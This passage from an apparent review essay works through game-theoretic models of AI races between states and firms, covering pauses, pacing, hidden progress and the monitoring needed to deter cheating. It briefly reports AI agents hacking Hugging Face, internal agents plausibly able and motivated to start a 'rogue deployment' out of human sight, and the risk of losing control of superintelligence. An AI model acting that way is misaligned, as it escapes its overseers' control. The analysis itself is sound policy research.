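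Roussel and his co-authors also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. About 60% supported a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published polling in 2025 in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

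These polls show that worry is widespread in the United States, but not whether it is rising, because their questions differed and nobody repeated one over time. A voter can also worry about extinction and still want to beat China, so the polls provide little evidence about $C$, the size of the loss compared with the prize, as the people deciding whether to race see it.

The paper's evidence about governments is more relevant. In late 2023, the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But a state can take all of these steps while continuing to race.

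### Racing toward an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a larger catastrophe does not discourage the race.

Two states are already racing to build general AI, and each must decide when to deploy it. The system is worth $V$ and works safely with probability $\pi$. Deploying it costs $I$, and if it fails, both states suffer a loss of $D$. Suppose the state that deploys first takes the whole prize. The payoffs are then

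$$\text{first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected cost of ruin, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and going first is better than going second as soon as $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$. To expect a gain from deploying, however, a state needs $V$ to exceed

$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose $\pi = 0.85$, $I = 10$ and $D = 300$. Going first is better than going second once $V$ exceeds 11.8, but deployment is worthwhile only above 64.7. At $V = 40$, the first state to deploy expects to lose 21 and the second expects to lose 45. Each would rather go first, so both rush. Multiplying $D$ by ten leaves the lower threshold at 11.8 but raises the upper one to 541, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

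Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of $-(1-\pi)D$. The losses from war no longer cancel out, so the threshold for attacking rises with those losses.

The cancellation is exact only if both states are equally careful. If a state thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the same numbers give a threshold below zero, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. In this case a larger $D$ speeds up the race, so the states that most fear a catastrophe hurry the most. If the state instead thought its rival's system was five percentage points safer than its own, its threshold would rise to 29.4, and a larger $D$ would discourage it from deploying.

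For similar reasons, Tan expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That is too strong even within the model, because states would probably also learn from a disaster that their systems are less safe than they thought. If $\pi$ fell from 0.85 to 0.5, the threshold for going first would rise from 11.8 to 20, still far below the level at which deployment is worthwhile, now 320.

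### Why the models disagree

At $V = 40$, Tan compares going first, which loses 21, with going second, which loses 45. If neither state deploys, both get 0, so a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too. This is a trust game, and Tan's conclusion that the states will race depends on assuming that the rival will deploy.

Tan defends this assumption by distinguishing between a race that has begun and one that hasn't. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, researchers at RAND, modelled states that can still choose whether to start a race, and found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan instead models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.

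Waiting might also break down if $V$ keeps growing. Both states know that deployment will be worthwhile once $V$ passes 64.7, so each wants to deploy just before the other. This moves the date earlier until $V$ is only 11.8 and going first has no advantage left. Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so the paper doesn't work through this process. The process would stop if each state could be sure that the other couldn't deploy. Tan accepts that a leader with such assurance would go back to weighing the risks.

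| Model | If both hold back | If only one holds back | Effect of a costlier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | They share the prize safely | It faces a 15% risk instead of 25% | Makes a pause stable, and eventually best whatever the other does |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | One of them wins safely | It may still win, and win safely | The same |
| Tan | Not among the options compared | It faces the same risk as if it had deployed | None on the decision to deploy |

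The disagreement is therefore about what a state can prevent by holding back. Tan points out that, as the model predicts, the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. But leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have acted the same way.

### Is the race a trust game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states can avoid a race to superintelligence because the race is a trust game. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed, and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions without defending them, and argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI, and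 a dangerous concentration of power at home.

The case for a mutual pause depends heavily on the assumption that each state wants only to survive. If survival is worth 1 to a state, and both ruin and domination by a rival are worth 0, it gets 1 under a mutual pause and 0.85 if it races alone with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Such a state already survives under the pause, so it gains nothing by winning, and any risk of catastrophe makes the pause stable. A state that also wants to dominate its rivals has something to gain from racing, as in the worked example.

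But a state that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0, while two racing states each get 0.375 if they are equally likely to win and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. Pausing is then in a state's interest only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will pause too.

Katzke and Futerman think that much less trust would be enough, and that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect". In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so a state should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will. A pause requires more trust when racing is less risky, as in their other example. There, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. They say that a state concerned with survival would go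 ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

### Would winning be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power very rapidly and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere in time.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could undermine deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that it would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the other side could respond with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a state with a huge lead in AI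 couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

*Against racing to AGI* likewise questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If not, the other states could hold out together and might eventually catch up, so losing would be much less frightening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that espionage might make any lead short-lived. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this is not independent support. The three are less confident than Fearon about the limits of superintelligence, and suggest that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

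These doubts about whether winning is decisive make a pause easier to sustain. Suppose that in the worked example a lone racer that avoids catastrophe gets 0.7 of the prize and the other state keeps 0.3. A mutual pause is then stable once $C$ reaches 0.63 instead of 2.33, and pausing alone is in a state's interest once $C$ reaches 1.2 instead of 3.75. There is less to gain from racing if winning isn't decisive, and if it is, advocates of racing still have to answer the argument about danger. Their position is strongest if winning is decisive and the risk of catastrophe is small.

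### Would a race bring war or loss of control?

A state that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, energy and staff it would need. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to be careful. Espionage by the follower doesn't solve the problem, because success would erase the leader's advantage and failure would give the follower more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly went to war, though players in a game don't face the consequences real leaders would.

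Rendall and colleagues are less sure. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict. Even if Fearon is right about deterrence, leaders might attack because they believe he is wrong, as Karl Mueller points out in the same RAND collection.

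The prospect of an attack affects the two thresholds differently. Suppose this prospect raises a lone racer's total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 25%, while two evenly matched racers don't attack each other and still face 25%. A mutual pause is then stable when $C$ is at least 1, but pausing alone is never in a state's interest. Fear of war therefore helps states keep to a pause but doesn't give either one a reason to pause first.

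Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, although they later call the probability "high". They mainly argue from the premise that superintelligence is decisive. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be an existential threat if it escaped control. To outpace every rival, it would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. This is a good reason to think the risk is higher if winning is decisive, but it doesn't show how high. As evidence that current systems knowingly break rules, Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That makes the concern less speculative, but it doesn't establish the probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

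The danger to democracy is the weakest deterrent of the three. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of their own country as easily as they could foreign rivals, which would make a coup far more likely. Citizens have good reason to fear this, but the people deciding whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

### Would leaders see the danger?

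The argument for mutual restraint is much weaker if leaders rate the risk low. In the worked example, a mutual pause is stable when $C \ge (0.5 - p)/p$, where $p$ is the risk that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. $C$ must be at least 2.33 if leaders put that risk at 15%, 9 if they put it at 5%, and 49 if they put it at 1%. Their estimates determine whether the pause is stable, even if the true risk is different.

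Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less worried about losing control. Taking the prize seriously but not the risk would be more dangerous. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Leaders who do see the risk might still accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

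The evidence that both states are racing is mixed. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. According to Rendall and colleagues, China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government wants, but American advocates of racing can cite it.

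A pause also requires both governments to see the danger. Suppose A accepts the risks in the worked example and puts $C$ at 5, while B agrees about $C$ but thinks a lone racer has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A does best to pause whatever B does. B expects 0.94 from racing alone and 0.5 from a shared pause, so it races. B would still race if A promised to keep its pause, but it would pause if evidence persuaded it that the risk was 15%.

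## How rivals can slow down together, and how secrecy undoes it

In most of the models so far, each side decides once whether to pause or race, but real companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) address the September 2026 calls for pacing and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

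### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is its speed added up over time, so a firm that races for two units of time gains 2. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

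The firms face no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In the model, the hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the arithmetic is easier if it jumps to a fixed level $h$ as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. A hazard of 0.75 then means a 53% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

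If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two capabilities, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

$$\exp(aA_1 - bA_2), \quad \text{with } a > b > 0.$$

A firm's profit therefore rises by $a$ for each unit of its own capability and falls by $b$ for each unit of its rival's. Because $a$ is larger than $b$, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate $r$.

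In this model the danger depends on how advanced the leading systems are, so existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call this state risk, as distinct from transition risk, which comes from developing something new and ends when development stops.

### When firms race and when they pace

Take $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and $r = 3$, and start both firms level at the threshold. If both pace at speed 0.5, they face no risk and their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. The future is then worth $1/(3-0.5) = 0.4$ to each, measured in multiples of its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the firms could lose everything at rate $h$, so the future is worth $1/(2+h)$. Pacing is at least as good for both when $h$ is 0.5 or more. In general the condition is

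$$h \ge (1-g)(a-b).$$

The right-hand side is the extra growth both firms get by racing together. If the hazard is below that, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm could start racing and do better whatever its rival did.

Above that cutoff, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a leader is at the threshold and its rival will always race. If the leader slows to speed $g$, it gives up growth of $(1-g)a$ but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Racing is its best reply only if $h$ is at most $(1-g)a$, which is 1 in the example.

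| Hazard, with $g = 0.5$ | General range | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below $(1-g)(a-b)$ | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Above $(1-g)a$ | Pacing, but not a rule of always racing |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the fixed hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the rising one does.

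The results in the top and bottom rows are weaker than they look. In the top row, the firms might still cooperate in ways short of permanent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an endless race is the only possible outcome if, in addition, $r + h$ is greater than $(a^2+b^2)/(a-b)$. That limit is 5 in the example, and $r + h$ is at most 3.5, so the proof does not apply. In the bottom row, always racing is not an equilibrium because a firm in the lead would slow down. But a firm exactly level with a rival that never slows down would still race, since the rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

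Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At $g = 0.9$ they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing is now only slightly faster than the safe pace. A hazard of 0.15, which allowed only racing before, now allows pacing too, and at a hazard of 0.75 always racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress may not rule out always racing, because danger builds up slowly when racing barely outpaces safety. With the same $a$, $b$ and $r$, always racing remains an equilibrium however close $g$ gets to 1, provided the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

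### Why a leader might let its rival catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader has to decide whether to let it.

Suppose the hazard is 0.75 and the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead. The leader will slow down only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. Racing is worth $1/2.75 = 0.364$ to the leader. If it paces instead, the follower closes the gap in 0.2 units of time, and the leader's profit stays flat meanwhile because the follower's progress cancels its own. If both firms then pace, the leader's plan is worth 0.370, which is more than racing is worth. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too, and its plan is worth only 0.350.

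For a gap of $G$, waiting and then pacing together is worth

$$\frac{1}{3} + \left(0.4 - \frac{1}{3}\right)e^{-6G}.$$

This is more than 0.364 only if $G$ is below about 0.13, where the leader earns roughly 1.5 times as much as the follower. A leader further ahead than that would race forever. A big lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, because it has to give up the lead before joint pacing can begin, whereas in Armstrong's model a big lead makes the leader more careful. Once the hazard passes 1, a leader at the threshold waits no matter how far ahead it is.

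An agreement that would have held at the threshold can fail if the firms wait too long to pause, because firms already above the threshold stay exposed while safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.75, two level firms will pause only if they are within about 0.04 of the threshold, and beyond that they race forever. At a hazard of 5 they will pause from as far as 0.17 away, but at 20 the limit falls to 0.11 because they would be unlikely to survive a longer wait.

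### When the threat of a race keeps firms pacing

Those strategies depend only on where the firms stand now. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one departs from pacing, and then both race forever.

For a wider range of profit functions, they show that permanent pacing can be an equilibrium if and only if each firm prefers it to a mutual race at every capability level they will reach. This assumes that the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)a$. Up to that limit, racing is a firm's best reply to a racing rival, so the threat to race is credible. In the example, the grim trigger works for hazards from 0.5 to 1. Above 1, a firm that found itself ahead would rather slow down than carry out the threat, but pacing no longer depends on the threat.

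This condition is hard to meet because it must hold at every capability level. If racing will become more profitable than pacing at some later stage, the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to pace, even if both prefer pacing today.

Firms can also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. If they are patient enough ($r + h$ below $a$), some equilibria give both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. The firms take turns, with one racing above the safety threshold while the other waits, and the threat of an endless race stops either from racing out of turn. The public bears a risk that pacing would have avoided. The firms in the worked example are too impatient to sustain these equilibria.

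### Hidden progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Now suppose a firm keeps a new model internal for a time $L$ before releasing it. The rival learns of the model only at release, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that cheats can race for $L$ units of time before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of $(1-g)L$. The lead is permanent because both firms race at the same top speed after the rival reacts.

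With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.75, pacing is worth 0.4. Measured from the release of the first model built in secret, cheating is worth

$$\int_0^L e^{-2.25s}\,ds + e^{0.5L}\int_L^\infty e^{-2.75s}\,ds = \frac{1-e^{-2.25L}}{2.25} + \frac{e^{-2.25L}}{2.75}.$$

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The rate of 2.25 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheat's own growth, plus 0.5 for the rival's progress and 0.75 for the hazard. Once the rival races, its progress costs the cheat 1 instead of 0.5, so the rate rises to 2.75. The factor $e^{0.5L}$ is the benefit of the permanent lead. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when

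$$e^{-2.25L} = 0.55, \quad \text{that is, when } L \approx 0.27.$$

If capability stays hidden for longer than that, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The limit depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

These units don't correspond to months or years. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm valued a dollar next year at five cents today. The useful result is that the less dangerous the technology seems, the sooner firms need to learn of each other's progress. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of secrecy, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

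AI companies may well keep their best models private. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. One interviewee suggested that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained from them. Others thought that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would bring new capabilities into the open. These forecasts come from a small group and don't include estimates of how long models would stay private.

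The model also assumes that a secret lead stays the same size, which is doubtful. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the first company with transformative internal systems would gain compounding advantages in research. If so, its secret lead would keep growing, and pacing would break down at a lower level of secrecy than the table suggests.

The other assumption is that a model poses no risk before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment is far short of a disaster that ends an industry. But if hidden models are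 dangerous, a rival that cheats takes on risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies provided non-public information about trends in the pace of progress, as well as access to their models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, the rival has to find out, so an evaluator who tells only the company and the public authorities doesn't shorten the delay unless they warn the rival.

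Disclosure can also provoke a race. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might speed up their own research. This fits the earlier models, in which firms that learn they are close rivals cut back on safety.

### If stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), assumes transition risk, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of capability and the firms were safe as long as neither reached it. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. The hazard depends on how advanced the frontier is, but it disappears once both firms have stopped. They then go on earning from what they have built.

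If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival had never advanced beyond its starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly assumed that the rival's technology would not advance. Such a firm overestimates the profit from going further, so if even it wants to stop, no firm has a good reason to continue. A firm that stops at the upper limit also knows its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh's August 2026 revision keeps both limits.

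Even with perfect information, stopping within these limits can still be very dangerous, and most of the danger from rivalry remains. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a market, and a firm's profit depends both on its own technology and on how far it is ahead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. With values from the paper's charts, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5 units of capability. The chance of a disaster before the frontier reaches the lower limit is 44%, and before it reaches the upper limit, 78%. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their capabilities, both would stop at 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

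Slow detection makes this worse. Suppose one firm stops and its rival finds out only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the risk its rival is creating. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although equilibria in which they stop still exist.

In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That is a long delay, since a race at the example's hazard of 1 would end in disaster after one unit on average. With an average delay of 15 units, the news would arrive before a disaster only about 6% of the time. A firm would still stop because a safe future is worth 10 times its current profit, while an endless race is worth only 1.2 times. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable average delay falls to 7 units.

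When detection is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first. While they wait each other out, in what game theorists call a war of attrition, the frontier moves past the upper limit. The bound on the expected overshoot falls toward zero as detection speeds up.

### Trust in the rival

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be rational or might be a "crazy" type that keeps racing whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. For an average detection delay of 2, the paper's example has three zones:

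| Trust in the rival | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Every equilibrium is a race to ruin |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4%. As with the delays, these thresholds are low because the race in the example is so dangerous. Even with instant detection, a firm needs at least 4.7% trust to stop first at a hazard of 1, and 13% at a hazard of 0.6.

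Faster detection can help or hurt, depending on how firms plan to stop. If one firm stops first and waits for the other to follow, faster detection helps it because its rival will respond sooner. But if the firms agree to stop together at a set moment, faster detection undermines the agreement. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if the proof will arrive quickly.

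At a trust level of 8.3%, the paper's example works out as follows:

| Average delay in detecting a stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Rational firms may stop together at once |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | They race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, so racing forever is no longer certain |

Shortening the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore eliminate the chance of an early stop, while cutting it below 0.56 would partly restore that chance. Even if detection were instant, the paper's bound allows up to a 30% chance that two rational firms never stop.

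At such a low level of trust, faster detection matters mainly to firms that misjudge each other. If only 8.3% of firms really were rational, two rivals would both be willing to stop less than 1% of the time, so improving detection would hardly reduce the total danger. Two rational firms that wrongly distrust each other could avoid disaster by stopping, and faster detection could either help them do so or prevent it.

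### Risk from existing systems

*Racing to Ruin* also sketches what changes if stopping leaves the existing danger in place. Let $h'$ be how much the hazard rises with a little more capability. A firm level with its rival then stops when its proportional gain in profit from that extra capability is no more than

$$\frac{h'}{r+h}.$$

A firm holds back when the risk grows fast enough. Suppose $r = 0.1$, the hazard rises by 0.1 per unit of capability, and the gain in profit is 0.2. At a hazard of 0.2, the expression equals 0.33, which exceeds the gain, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.9, it equals only 0.1, and the firm keeps going because it is already likely to lose everything and has little left to protect.

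This seems to contradict *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a higher hazard makes pacing easier. But safety catches up in that model, so firms that slow down can eventually escape the danger. If nothing reduces the risk from existing systems, stopping only prevents it from growing. Whether a high perceived danger encourages restraint therefore depends on whether a pause lets firms escape it.

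Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological progress may not be the safest option. If a risky technology already exists, further progress can speed up solutions to it and make society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive. Their argument is about technology in general and doesn't show that racing to build more capable AI reduces the danger from today's AI. It does count against a long pause in which safety work also stops.

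### What happens if the assumptions change

Both papers study two similar firms. Restraint is harder if the firms differ, because each one has to prefer it. In the worked example with $g = 0.5$, a firm whose profit grew with its own capability at a rate of 2.5 instead of 2 would pace only at a hazard of 0.75 or more, even if its rival would pace at 0.5.

Adding firms probably makes restraint harder on balance, though the effects are mixed. If each extra rival lowered a firm's profit as much as the first, a race among three would be less profitable than a race between two, so pacing would be more attractive by comparison. But each firm would also have to trust more rivals. A firm that is 90% sure that each of four rivals will hold back is only 66% sure that all four will, if its doubts about them are independent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential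 Risk*, find that risk depends on market structure and resource limits as well as on the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in their model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed.

Uncertainty about the hazard also makes restraint harder. In the worked example, firms that know the hazard is 0.6 will pace. If they instead think it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average is still 0.6, but racing is worth 0.406, slightly more than the 0.4 from pacing. The gain from racing if the technology turns out to be harmless outweighs the greater danger if it doesn't. Pacing also fails if only one firm sees the danger, as with the two states earlier.

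If safety progress depends on what the firms do, slowing down could raise or lower $g$. If slowing down freed staff and computing power for safety research and raised $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6, firms would pace at any hazard above 0.4. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, slowing down might instead reduce $g$ to 0.3, and firms would pace only at a hazard of at least 0.7. The case for pacing is therefore much stronger if firms redirect their effort into safety than if they only delay their next model. They may be reluctant to redirect it, because a rival would benefit from the research without paying for it.

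Concern for people outside the company would make restraint easier, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Suppose a disaster caused the firm an additional loss equal to its profit over 0.4 units of time, because its leaders cared about the victims or expected to be held liable. The lower cutoff in the worked example would then halve, from 0.5 to 0.25. Other motives make restraint harder. Leaders who want to be first for its own sake gain more from racing than the profit, and a firm convinced that only it can build AI safely may refuse to let a rival catch up. Such a firm could behave just like the "crazy" type while believing it was acting responsibly.

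## Verification and the time left to respond to cheating

Two companies can keep to a shared pace only if each learns quickly when the other speeds up. States have the same problem, and they also need time to act on what they learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time a leading country and a follower would have to respond to cheating if both paused, and finds that this time shrinks as the pause goes on.

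### Why a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Own research covers a distance $a$ each month. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap $G$, so it slows down as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

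$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right) \text{ months.}$$

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, so that it would close the gap in six months at its present speed. If catching up instead takes 12 months, the formula implies that about 80% of that speed came from diffusion. The table gives monthly progress as a share of the original gap.

| Gap remaining | From diffusion | From own research | Total |
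|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13.3% | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| Half | 6.6% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| None | 0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up over time, diffusion is 81% of the follower's initial progress. This estimate is only as reliable as the 12-month catch-up time used to calculate it. Gan took that time and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and solved for the diffusion that would reconcile them. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% diffusion and an eight-month lead 58%.

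On these numbers, a leader that pauses alone has a year before the follower passes it. It could stay ahead for good by putting 0.86% of its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) into capability research. But that would not be enough for an agreement, because the follower would end up right behind the leader, leaving it almost no time to respond to anything.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

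Gan then lets both countries pause and asks whether either would cheat. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth $0.9 \times 3 - 0.2 = 2.5$ to each country, and a successful breakout is worth $0.8 \times 5 - 0.8 = 3.2$. The full table is a prisoner's dilemma:

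| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Monitoring can change the choice. If it exposes a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. Let $q$ be the chance of exposure in time. Compliance pays when

$$2.5 \ge 1.0q + 3.2(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q \ge \frac{0.7}{2.2} \approx 0.32.$$

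A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating because a country would gain only 0.7 if it cheated successfully and lose 1.5 if it were caught in time. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring at this level protects only against a rival that makes roughly the calculation Gan assumes.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible here because a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

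To turn detection into a price, Gan supposes that monitoring of intensity $m$ produces $m$ findings a month on average while a rival is cheating. Over a window of $w$ months, the chance of at least one finding is $1 - e^{-mw}$, which reaches 32% when $mw = 0.383$. Each country pays 27 per unit of $m$, so deterrence costs each of them $27 \times 0.383/w$, or about $10.3/w$. A country will pay that only if it is no more than its gain from cooperating instead of racing, which is $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$. The agreement is therefore possible when

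$$\frac{10.3}{w} \le 1.5, \quad \text{that is, if } w \ge 6.89 \text{ months.}$$

This one inequality combines the compliance condition, which sets how much monitoring the countries need, with the participation condition, which sets how much they will pay for. In general, if $T$, $C$ and $R$ are the payoffs from breakout, cooperation and a race, and $\eta$ is the price of monitoring, it reads

$$\frac{\eta}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} \le C - R.$$

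When the countries have different payoffs or different amounts of time to respond to cheating, monitoring must be strong enough to deter the country more tempted to cheat, without burdening the country that gains less from the agreement so much that it would rather not join. Even with such monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium, as in any trust game.

In this example, the parties can afford to deter each other even though they can't afford to be confident of catching each other. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and deterrence costs 0.86, well below the 1.5 that a government gains from the agreement. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout down to 10% would cost about 5.2, more than three times that gain. Even if the government spent the whole 1.5, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time.

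### How growing compute shortens the window

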